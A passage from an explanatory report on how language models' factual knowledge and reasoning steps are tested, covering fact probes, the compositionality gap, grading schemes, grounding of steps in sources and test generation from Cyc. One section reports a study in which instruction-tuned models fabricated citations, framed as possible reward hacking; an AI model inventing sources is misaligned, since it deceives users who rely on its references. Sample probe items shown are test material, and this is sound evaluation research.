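| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Final-answer accuracy is 80%, but in 16 of the 80 right answers (20%), the model failed a probe for a fact that the question needs, so it has not demonstrated the knowledge behind those answers. The table also shows that when the model failed a probe, it still got 16 of 30 questions right (53%). If the questions required every fact, that figure should be close to zero.

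In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) tested UnifiedQA, an early model that had to answer from stored knowledge. They split each two-hop question into its two simpler questions. When UnifiedQA got both simpler questions right, it answered 85% of the full questions correctly. When it got only the second right, it still answered 46% of the full questions correctly.

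One question asks for the stadium of the team that won the 2006 NFC championship, an American football title. The Seattle Seahawks won it, and they played at CenturyLink Field. A model named the Indianapolis Colts as the winner but answered the full question with CenturyLink Field. If it had reasoned from its own answer about the winner, it would have named the Colts' stadium.

A similar pattern appears in a newer model. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B two documents per question and removed every question that the models in the study could answer without having both documents. That filter should exclude most guesses and memorised answers. When the questions and documents were all in English, Gemma still got at least one of the simpler questions wrong for 12% of the questions it answered correctly. When the question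 was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it got only the question about the bridge wrong for 33% of the questions it answered correctly.

These were not all lucky guesses, however, as Gemma was apparently using information that it could not report when asked directly. Meng and colleagues measured how much the probability of the right answer fell when they removed words from each document. In the cases where Gemma had failed to identify the bridge, the document containing it still accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Accuracy on these cases also dropped sharply when the researchers added other documents on similar topics.

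The 16 questions in the invented table could therefore include some that the model answered by a shortcut, some where it used a fact it could not state, and some where the probe was faulty. The 20% is a reason to look at those answers more closely, but it does not measure how often the model guessed.

### Wrong answers with every fact known

The opposite cell of the table contains six questions that the model got wrong despite passing every probe. In an example of this kind from *CaKE* (2025), a model may know that Fyodor Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that the capital of Russia is Moscow, yet fail to name the capital of the country he was a citizen of.

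Press and colleagues called this the *compositionality gap* in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts that they found it in the GPT-3 family with two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and reports finding it again in newer models and on a wider range of tasks.

The Dostoyevsky example also shows how a test can create an apparent gap. Saint Petersburg was the capital of Russia during his lifetime, so a model that gave that answer would have combined the facts more carefully than whoever wrote the answer key, but the test would record a failure of reasoning.

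Studies also calculate percentages from different totals. The six questions are 6% of all the questions in the table, 9% of those for which the model had every fact, and 30% of the wrong answers. Meng and colleagues use wrong answers as the total and report 14% for English and 18% for Chinese when the question and documents share a language. Those figures are not comparable with a rate for questions whose facts the model knows.

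The middle figure, 9%, is the most useful for judging whether a model can combine facts, but it depends on the probes being accurate. A model that passes a probe once may not produce the same fact again. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question only if the model correctly answers every rewording of each fact probe and also answers each of the simpler questions as it arises in the full one. Its 390 questions are about dates and the order of events. The check on rewordings removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual single check would have accepted.

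Three models recalled the facts about equally reliably, at 87.7% to 89.9%. On questions that combined two facts, however, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of the 17 cases that passed both checks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 (12%) and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19 (47%). The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is probably real, but the difference between the two Qwen models could be chance. On questions that combined six or more facts, every model with enough cases to test failed at least two-thirds of them.

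These models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and letting them write out their reasoning cut their failure rate to between a third and a fifth of what it had been. Studies of how models work internally suggest one explanation. A model processes text through a fixed series of layers, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes retrieves the second fact too late in the series to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises similar findings, in which a model retrieves the bridge but its later layers often do not use it. Writing the bridge down lets the model start the next hop from the first layer. So a tester who reports a compositionality gap should also report whether the model was allowed to write intermediate steps.

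### Closing off the shortcuts

A fact-by-answer table shows possible shortcuts after the test. Several studies try to rule them out beforehand, so that a right answer is good evidence that the model combined the facts.

One method is to invent the facts, because no training text can link an invented person to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used 100,000 synthetic people and asked questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of these people, the models could usually name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most experiments they answered very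 few of the combined questions correctly.

Results on invented facts may not hold for real ones, since a real fact appears in many contexts in a model's training data. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt used real facts that rarely occur together, as in the question about Tesla's age and the elements. He wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning.

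Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and 34% of the three-hop questions. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four hops every model was at or near chance. These scores count all the questions, so some failures may come from missing facts. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the model may sometimes have reasoned without showing it in the response.

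Part of the improvement came from giving the models more text to process. Gemini's two-hop score was 46% when it answered immediately and 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers give the model more positions at which to compute, though they contain no information about the answer.

Another approach is to put the facts in the prompt, which rules out missing knowledge as an explanation for failure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by combining two of the earlier sentences. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), were right at most about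 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Those models are much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro and had only general training on text. Their results and Greenblatt's suggest that small models have difficulty combining facts without written steps and that large ones have become much better at it. A compositionality gap in one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

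### Concepts a model can define but not use

A question about a date tests nearly everything there is to know about that fact, but knowing a concept, such as a haiku or the sunk-cost fallacy, includes being able to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce their own, and edit text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

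The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example, and the same share of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The models also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about recognising examples wrong. The reported failure rate for these questions is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means no better than chance.

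Mancoridis and colleagues argue that asking people to define a concept is a good test of whether they understand it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. The researchers use the term *potemkin understanding* for when a model passes such a test without grasping the concept. They base the comparison with people on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, not on a measured human error rate.

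They also had models write new questions about concepts they seemed to know, answer them, and grade their own answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Such disagreements show that a model applies a concept inconsistently, but some may be slips that people also make.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be much lower now. Whatever the rates are, if a question requires a model to use a concept, the probe should test whether the model can apply it and not only define it.

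### From a fact to a probe

The standard way to make a fact probe goes back to *LAMA* (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They built it from existing collections of facts. A *triple* stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote a template, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, left the object blank and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The model passed if it ranked the right word first.

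BERT-large, one of the best language models of the time, passed 32.3% of the probes from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. The right word was in its top ten about 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on the facts a model has stored, since the model might have answered correctly with a different template.

LAMA marked some of BERT's answers wrong because of their spelling or form, even though BERT seemed to have stored the fact. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT's top answer was "Labour", but the answer key had "Labor". It completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", but the key had "dog". LAMA also accepted only single words, so it could not test a fact whose answer was "New York".

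Modern models answer in free text, so their answers can be any length, but the varied wording makes them harder to grade. A model asked who owns the Villiers station of the Paris Métro may answer "RATP Group" when the answer key has "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". Accepting any answer that shares enough letters with the key is unreliable, because the wrong answer "Paris" scores as a closer match than "RATP Group".

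Those examples come from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, September 2025). The paper introduced YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions based on YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata. About a third of the questions, such as "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?", have more than one correct answer. Under all-or-nothing marking, a model that named three teams out of four would fail.

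They give partial credit instead. Suppose the key lists Argentina, Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami, and a model answers with the three clubs and Spain. Its *precision* (the share of its answers that are right) and its *recall* (the share of the right answers that it gave) are both 3/4. The score is F1, which combines the two with the same formula that ProcessBench uses for its two accuracy figures. Since precision and recall are equal here, F1 is also 3/4, or 75%.

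To deal with aliases, the researchers used *retrieval-constrained decoding*, which restricts what the model can write without changing its parameters. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the software lets it choose only a token that continues a name on a list of candidate answers, which has one standard name for each answer. The model can then write the full standard name of RATP but none of its variants, so an exact comparison with the key works.

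| Model | Ordinary answers (F1, %) | Any of 3.6 million names | Only names that fit the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |

With the shorter lists, the small model scored slightly higher than the large model did when answering normally. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that testing models with ordinary decoding underestimates what they know.

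The conclusion is sound, but 46.0% is probably not the right estimate for the larger model. That model gained 13.7 points, but only 3.5 of them remained when it could choose from all 3.6 million names. The other 10.2 came from restricting the list to answers of the right kind, such as languages for a question about a language. This restriction helps a model express what it knows, but it also helps the model guess by elimination. In one example, the model's ordinary answer for the language of an Indian television series was "Punjabi", and its constrained answer was "Hindi", which is correct, so the constraint changed more than the wording.

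The method also requires control over how the model chooses each token, which companies do not usually offer for their best models. A tester without that control can collect the known aliases of each answer or have a person or a judge model compare the meanings.

### Guessing, declining and direction

Strict grading fails models that have a fact, but models that lack it can also pass by guessing, and how often they do depends on the facts in the test. In LAMA's Wikidata probes, a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, not far below BERT's 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues' scores are therefore a lower bound only with respect to wording, since guessing could have raised them. They acknowledge that BERT may have got some answers right from words that occur together. In YAGO-QA, always giving the most common answer has an F1 of only 5.1%, so this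 kind of guessing is a much smaller concern.

A tester can discourage guessing by letting the model decline to answer and penalising wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software, adds to the net score for a right answer, subtracts for a wrong one and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

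On this version, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Scores have risen quickly since the original version launched in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

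The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's responses other than correct ones that are wrong answers, not partial answers or refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly declines the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Fable therefore recalls more facts, but Gemini is less likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the fact.

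In a fact-by-answer table, the same rule about declining should apply to the fact probes and the full question. If only the probes allow a model to decline, it may decline to give a low-confidence date and then use that date to answer the full question. The table would then show a right answer with a missing fact.

A probe should run in the same direction as the question that uses the fact, because a model may be able to recall the fact in only one direction. In a 2023 paper that Mancoridis and colleagues cite, Berglund and others reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", a failure they called the *reversal curse*. A model might correctly give the year Abraham Lincoln died and still be unable to name the American president who died in 1865. LAMA leaves only the object blank, so it tests whether a model can say where Dante was born but not whether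 it can name a poet born in Florence.

A probe should also require no more knowledge than the question does. One question that Jiang and colleagues used was who led France from 1979 until 2012. (The dataset gives Nicolas Sarkozy as the answer, although he took office in 2007.) The matching probe is who led France in 2012, and its answer key requires both Sarkozy and François Hollande, who succeeded him that year. A model that named only Sarkozy failed the probe, even though his was the name the full question required.

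The Lincoln question has the same problem. A model that has stored only that Lincoln died in the 1860s would fail a probe for the exact year, but that fact is enough to answer "no". Asking whether he died before 1900 would match the question better, but a model that guessed would have a 50% chance of passing.

### How probe errors change the table

Small errors in the probes can have a large effect on the comparison. Suppose a model has stored every fact behind its 80 right answers, each question needs two facts, and each probe wrongly fails a stored fact 10% of the time. Both probes would pass for 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), so about 15 of the 80 right answers would appear to lack a fact. That is almost as many as the 16 in the invented table, although none was a guess.

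Asking each probe in several wordings helps, but the rule for combining the results should depend on the cases under study. Yu and colleagues require a model to pass every wording, which suits a study of the compositionality gap because a model that does so probably has the facts. In a study of right answers given despite a missing fact, the same rule would add errors, because a single awkward wording could make a known fact look missing.

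A better approach is to sort facts into known, missing and uncertain. A fact is known if the model answers every wording of the question correctly, missing if it answers every wording incorrectly, and uncertain otherwise. The tester can then count a right answer as unsupported only if it depends on a missing fact, and measure the compositionality gap using only questions whose facts are all known. If 5 of the 16 right answers depend on a missing fact and the other 11 depend on uncertain facts but no missing ones, the share of credited answers without demonstrated knowledge is between 6% and 20%.

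## Linking each step to the facts it uses

Fact probes show what a model has stored, and step checks show whether its inferences hold, but neither shows which fact a step uses. A tester can record which fact each step uses, whether that fact is true, and whether it supports the step.

For the step "Lincoln died before the first powered flight", the record would list 1865 for his death and 1903 for the flight, give a reliable source for each, and confirm that the first year is earlier than the second. If the model gave 1885 as the year of Lincoln's death, the record would show that the date is false but would support the step if it were true. If the model cited only Lincoln's home state, the record would show that the fact is true but doesn't support the step.

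Some steps only combine earlier facts. *SAFE* (2026), a method for questions that come with reference passages, therefore has its model judge check different kinds of steps differently. If a step takes a fact from a passage, the judge checks whether the passage contains or contradicts it. If a step is a calculation, comparison or inference, the judge checks whether it is valid.

### Required facts that a solution never uses

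Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, listed the facts for each question in advance so that a judge can detect when one is missing. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, for the facts that help answer each of 14,043 MMLU questions correctly. Software then grouped statements with similar meanings and kept the most central one from each group, leaving 112,780 facts, about eight per question.

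An evaluator model reads each trace and labels every listed fact as correctly applied, incorrectly applied or not applied. The labels give two scores:

knowledge precision = correctly applied facts / all applied facts

knowledge recall = correctly applied facts / all listed facts

If a trace applies five of eight listed facts and gets four of them right, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. The evaluator is a small model trained to copy GPT-4o's labels. Its F1 scores of about 95% measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

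Hwang and colleagues tested 13 open models. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Final-answer accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall when right (%) | Recall when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.4 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.1 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0 | 86.3 | 75.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 64.6 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 76.0 |

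All 13 models had lower recall on the questions they got wrong, meaning they used a smaller share of the listed facts. Recall also varied more between models than precision did. For the DeepSeek models, though, the evaluator read only the explanation that follows the model's thinking, so it counted a fact that appeared only in the thinking as unused.

The researchers also had Llama3-8B-Instruct retry questions it had got wrong after misapplying at least one fact. When the prompt included both the misapplied and the unused facts, it got 66.2% right. Some of that gain may have come from facts that hinted at the answer. For example, one question asks what a common nuclear fission reactor does, and the answer is that it heats water. One of the facts listed for that question is that reactors have to heat water to make steam, which nearly gives the answer away.

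On the same question, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct correctly applied all seven listed facts, for 100% precision and recall. It then chose "generates electricity directly" as the option closest to the truth, even though those facts contradicted that choice. Neither score measures whether the conclusion follows from the facts. False statements about anything else also don't lower precision, because the evaluator labels only the listed facts.

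### True facts that do not support the step

In one trace, a model had to work out who won the Battle of Borodino. According to its reference text, the French won, although the Russian army had "accepted, and withstood" the battle. The model quoted those words as evidence that the Russians had won. The quotation is accurate, so checking only its accuracy would not catch the error.

The example comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark in which every claim in a step must appear in the supplied references or follow from them. *GRACE* calls such steps "faithful", but "supported" is a clearer word because the term does not mean that the model relied on those steps to reach its answer.

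Ten models produced about 160,000 traces for questions from four existing datasets, two with multi-hop questions about Wikipedia passages and two with logic questions from exams. To find out what kinds of error occur, Pham and colleagues had a model criticise steps in its own words. Software sorted about 30,000 of these criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. Four concern the handling of facts, such as contradicting a reference or attaching a fact to the wrong person. The other four concern inference, such as reversing a rule or claiming too much. In one case of claiming too much, the model followed a passage about "almost all" advances in genetic research with a sentence about every advance.

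The test set has 437 traces with 2,044 steps. Two people labelled each step independently, and a more experienced annotator settled any disagreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the first two was 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error.

Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers chose traces on which model judges had disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in general. It also includes errors that the model later repaired. In one trace, the model accepted an argument that a man had committed fraud by selling a defective bicycle, then corrected this in the next step because he hadn't known about the defect.

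The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 for finding unsupported steps and 72.1 for naming the type of error. Giving a judge a list of error types to look for helps. Without it, Gemma 4 31B's F1 for finding unsupported steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

GRACE tests whether the references support a step, not whether the step is true. One question required finding the main airport of the city where a football club is based. The model correctly recalled that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but the annotators marked the step as unsupported because no reference contained that fact. This rule suits a system that must work only from a client's documents, but not a test of stored knowledge.

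A false step can count as supported if it repeats an error in a reference. For example, one reference dates the Circus Maximus, a Roman stadium, to the "Old Kingdom era", a term that normally refers to Egypt more than a thousand years before Rome existed.

### Sources that are out of date

Medical facts can change when a new edition of a guideline appears. If a list of facts has no sources or dates, testers can't tell from it which entries to recheck. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced Med Evidence Bench in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* so that testers could find those entries. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items and 6,411 scoring criteria, and linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to the passage that justifies it.

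The passages come from a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. Each record includes the document's title, year and version, along with conditions such as the patient group, type of test, units and threshold. Reviewers checked that these conditions fit the patient in the item, because a threshold that is correct for adults may not support a conclusion about a child. If a new edition changes the threshold, the benchmark's maintainers can find every criterion that relies on the old one. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried this with successive editions.

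The benchmark has three levels. The first has 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The second has 852 short scenarios that include the clinical question and the information needed to answer it. The third has 365 complete laboratory reports with little background, and the model has to work out the clinical problem.

Each criterion is worth a number of points, and the Evidence Trace Score (ETS) is the share of available points that a model earns:

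ETS = Σ_i s_i P_i / Σ_i D_i

For item i, D_i is the number of points available and P_i is the number earned. The factor s_i is 0 if the response contains any of the item's listed safety errors, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a model earns 8 out of 10 points on each of two items, but makes a listed safety error on the second by misusing a key threshold. Its points on the second item then count as 0, so its score is 8/20, or 0.4.

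Ten systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions, between 0.292 and 0.658 on the scenarios, and between 0.182 and 0.447 on the laboratory reports. Models that can recall a guideline when asked about it often fail to use it for a patient. Some of the drop may occur because the guideline questions are multiple-choice, while the other two tasks require written answers.

On the laboratory reports, the average score was 0.770 for identifying the relevant findings, 0.165 for matching the findings to evidence, and 0.366 for applying the evidence to the patient. Models probably scored lower on matching than on applying because the matching criteria required a response to state the rule and name a source, while the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore apply the right rule but lose the points for matching because it didn't name the source.

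A model judge graded the written answers. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements of one model's responses to laboratory reports. Physicians agreed least on whether a response had applied the evidence properly, with each physician's agreement with the others between 0.48 and 0.69 on the same scale as before. This judgement is the closest to deciding whether a fact supports a step, so low agreement on it limits how precise any such score can be.

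Med Evidence Bench links its scoring criteria, not the model's own steps, to the evidence. The judge receives the case, the response and the criteria, but doesn't look up the sources the response names, so it could miss an invented one.

### Sources that do not exist

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking models to name their sources can greatly increase the number of responses with fake sources. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions have a well-known source, a third have only an obscure one, and a third have no correct source. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model, which leaves less room to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

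The main analysis covered twelve versions of open models. Three were base models, trained only to continue text, and nine had received further training to follow instructions. Those nine fabricated at least one citation in an estimated 34% of their responses to a neutral prompt, and in 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the figure was about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Adding three more models barely changed the 34% and 74% figures.

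The rise occurs partly because a response with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of the request shrank considerably but did not disappear.

To identify fake citations, software first searched databases of publications and court cases, and a model with web search then examined the citations that the databases had not confirmed. A citation to a real work with the wrong year still counted as real, but one that combined a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated, because no such work exists.

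On 50 citations, the database search alone agreed with human labels 46% of the time, and adding the model raised this to 96%. In a later sample of 150 that included more fabricated citations, the combined method was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. One person supplied all the human labels, so the difference between the prompts is more reliable than either percentage. The study tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may be very different for the best systems of 2026.

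A real source may not support the claim attached to it. The study had a category for this, but the judge never used it, so the rate of zero doesn't show that such citations are rare. A tester who asks for a source with every step has to confirm that the source exists, that it is current, and that the relevant passage supports the step. GRACE makes the first check easy by giving the model a numbered set of references to cite.

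### Premises that experts leave unstated

Human experts don't write down every fact they use. In the Lincoln question, for example, few people would state the rule that connects the two dates. A strict checker given only those dates would have to reject a good argument.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tested how often the steps in human-written reference solutions fail to follow from the premises cited for them. The solutions came from P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems for which people wrote out each step and cited its premises. A model translated the steps into formal logic, and a program called Z3 checked them. Of the 1,305 steps checked, 230 (17.6%) did not follow from their cited premises, but 191 of those 230 did follow when Z3 could use all the premises in the problem.

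In one example, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician. The second is that he belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The conclusion that some German politician belonged to both is correct, but the annotator cited only the second premise and so left out the fact that Schmidt was a German politician.

Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 failures by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to mistakes in the dataset. So only about 9% of the 230 failures were confirmed reasoning errors. A benchmark that treated every failed check as bad reasoning would be wrong about most of them, even for solutions written by people.

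Some problems state every premise needed to solve them. In ordinary subjects, a step may depend on a premise that appears in neither the question nor the solution. One remedy is to check each step twice, first against the facts it cites and then against those facts plus a fixed list of background knowledge. If a step passes only the second check, its inference is sound but its citation is incomplete. The list has to be fixed because a judge that can add any premise can make a bad argument pass. A proof tree avoids the problem by listing every premise, including the obvious ones.

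### Different routes that need different facts

A list of required facts, like a reasoning skeleton, can penalise a correct solution that takes another route. In a calculus problem from Hwang and colleagues, water drips from the tip of an upside-down cone at 3 cm³ per minute. The cone is 2 cm high with a radius of 1 cm, and the question is how fast the water level is changing when it is half a centimetre below the top. The list for this problem has nine facts, including the formula for the volume of a cone, the chain rule and implicit differentiation.

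A shorter solution uses none of those. The water is 1.5 cm deep, so by similar triangles its surface has a radius of 0.75 cm. The level falls at a speed equal to the outflow divided by the area of the surface:

3 / (π × 0.75²) = 16 / (3π) cm per minute

This is the right answer, and it needs only about three of the nine facts, so its recall would be about 33%.

One of the nine facts is also false. It gives the derivative of the water's volume with respect to its height as (π/3)r², which treats the radius as constant. The radius shrinks as the water level falls, so the correct derivative is πr². An evaluator that relied on the list could mark a correct solution as misapplying this fact.

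Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to check a sample of about 4,000 of their facts, and it accepted 94.1%. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the rejected facts and found that only a third were wrong, which suggests that about 2% of the sample was false. Because they reviewed only rejected facts, this estimate leaves out any false ones that GPT-4o accepted.

Their training experiments also show that low recall does not always mean poor reasoning. They trained one version of Llama3-8B-Instruct to prefer solutions that use many of the listed facts and another to prefer solutions that use few. Recall was 92.6% for the first and 74.4% for the second, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 70.1% and 70.6%. Low recall is a reason to read a solution, but graders should not deduct marks for it alone. Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by writing a separate list of facts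 for each known route, or by requiring only the facts that every route needs.

Med Evidence Bench has a similar difficulty because its evidence comes mostly from Chinese guidelines. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a response based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit.

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) introduces LogicScore, which scores answers without a list of required facts. A model maps the people, places and other things an answer mentions, and the score depends on how well the facts about them connect into a path of reasoning. An answer can score well even if nobody anticipated its reasoning, but LogicScore doesn't check whether the facts are true, so a tester still has to compare them with a source.

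## Generating tests from curated knowledge bases

Software can produce a proof tree by itself if the facts and rules are already in a form it can reason over. Cyc, the database that Chaudhri and colleagues suggest as a source of tests, is the best-known attempt to put common sense into such a form.

### What Cyc records

Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc works in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which is partly an insider's account because Lenat founded the project. Cyc's staff write each statement by hand in a logical language called CycL and check that it is normally true and as general as is useful. By 2023 they had entered tens of millions. Almost all are general rules, such as that animals have heads, because Cyc can look up most particular facts in outside databases. For the Lincoln question, Cyc is therefore more likely to contain the rule about people and machines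 than the two dates.

Cyc's staff find rules worth adding by looking for places where a writer relies on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the word "its" refers to the horse. Replacing "head" with "roof" makes it refer to the barn. The two sentences work like a Winograd schema, except that the staff also write down the knowledge that determines what "its" refers to, such as the fact that barns have roofs but not heads. The organisers of the Winograd challenge had no written record of this knowledge when they considered grading explanations.

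Each statement in Cyc belongs to a *microtheory*, a context with its own assumptions. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories for things like periods, places, fields and the beliefs of particular groups. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. A time-travel story in which Lincoln flies in a plane would need its own microtheory, because the usual rule that people can't use things invented after their death would not hold there.

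Cyc's *inference engine*, the software that derives conclusions from the stored statements, combines more than 1,100 specialised methods. It records every fact and rule behind a conclusion and the source of each. In one of Lenat and Marcus's examples, the engine has to determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and they smile when they are happy. The engine assumes that the person is not smiling and combines these rules with the description of the scene until it reaches a contradiction.

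The record of such a derivation is a ready-made answer key because it lists the facts the conclusion needs, the rule each step applies and the earlier steps it builds on. Without one, graders have to work these out themselves or ask models for them, as Hwang and colleagues did when they compiled their lists of required facts.

But the answer key is only as reliable as the rules behind it, and nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. If each of the six rules in the smiling example held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74% of the time. Rules can also conflict. Suppose that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque. For Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and gives priority to the one from the more specific rule. The test generator has to use that argument,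 because the first one it finds might support the wrong answer. The key should also include "probably" if any rule in the argument allows exceptions.

### From one proof tree to a set of questions

A generator could turn these records into tests like this:

1. Choose a conclusion that the engine can derive but that is not itself a stored statement.
2. Extract the proof tree.
3. Put the conclusion, the facts and the rules into plain language.
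4. Write one probe for each fact and one for each inference.
5. Add altered versions in which a premise is false, and have the engine work out the new answers.
6. Have people check a random sample.

For the Lincoln question, the proof tree has two facts (F), two rules (R) and two steps (S). In the rules, p stands for any person, m for any kind of machine, and d and f for years:

```
F1  died(Lincoln, 1865)
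F2  firstFlew(Aeroplane, 1903)
R1  died(p, d) and firstFlew(m, f) and d < f  →  diedBefore(p, m)
R2  diedBefore(p, m)  →  not couldRide(p, m)

S1  diedBefore(Lincoln, Aeroplane)      from F1, F2, R1 and 1865 < 1903
S2  not couldRide(Lincoln, Aeroplane)   from S1 and R2
```

This tree is enough for a small test:

| Item | Question | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | Could Abraham Lincoln have ridden in a powered aeroplane? | No |
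| Probe for F1 | In what year did Lincoln die? | 1865 |
| Probe for F2 | In what year did a powered aeroplane first fly? | 1903 |
| Probe for S1 | Someone died in 1865, and a kind of machine first flew in 1903. Did the person die before the machine first flew? | Yes |
| Probe for S2 | Someone died before any machine of a certain kind had flown. Could that person have ridden in one? | No |
| Altered F1 | Suppose Lincoln had died in 1910. Would the date of the first flight still rule out a ride? | No |
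| Altered F1 | Suppose Lincoln had died in 1885. Would the date of the first flight still rule out a ride? | Yes |

The probes for the inferences leave out Lincoln's name so that a model can't answer them from what it has stored about him.

The altered versions need careful wording. If Lincoln had died in 1910, R1 would no longer apply and the proof would fail. That would not show that he could have ridden in an aeroplane, so the question has to ask whether the premises rule it out.

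The engine can also try other years of death, which would show that the proof works for any year before 1903. This gives the first probe a second answer key, so the probe need not require more knowledge than the question does.

Reviewers have to look for false facts, exceptions to the rules, and sentences whose meaning no longer matches the logic. If they find no faults in a random sample of 300 items, very probably less than 1% of the whole set is faulty.

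### Why Cyc is hard to use

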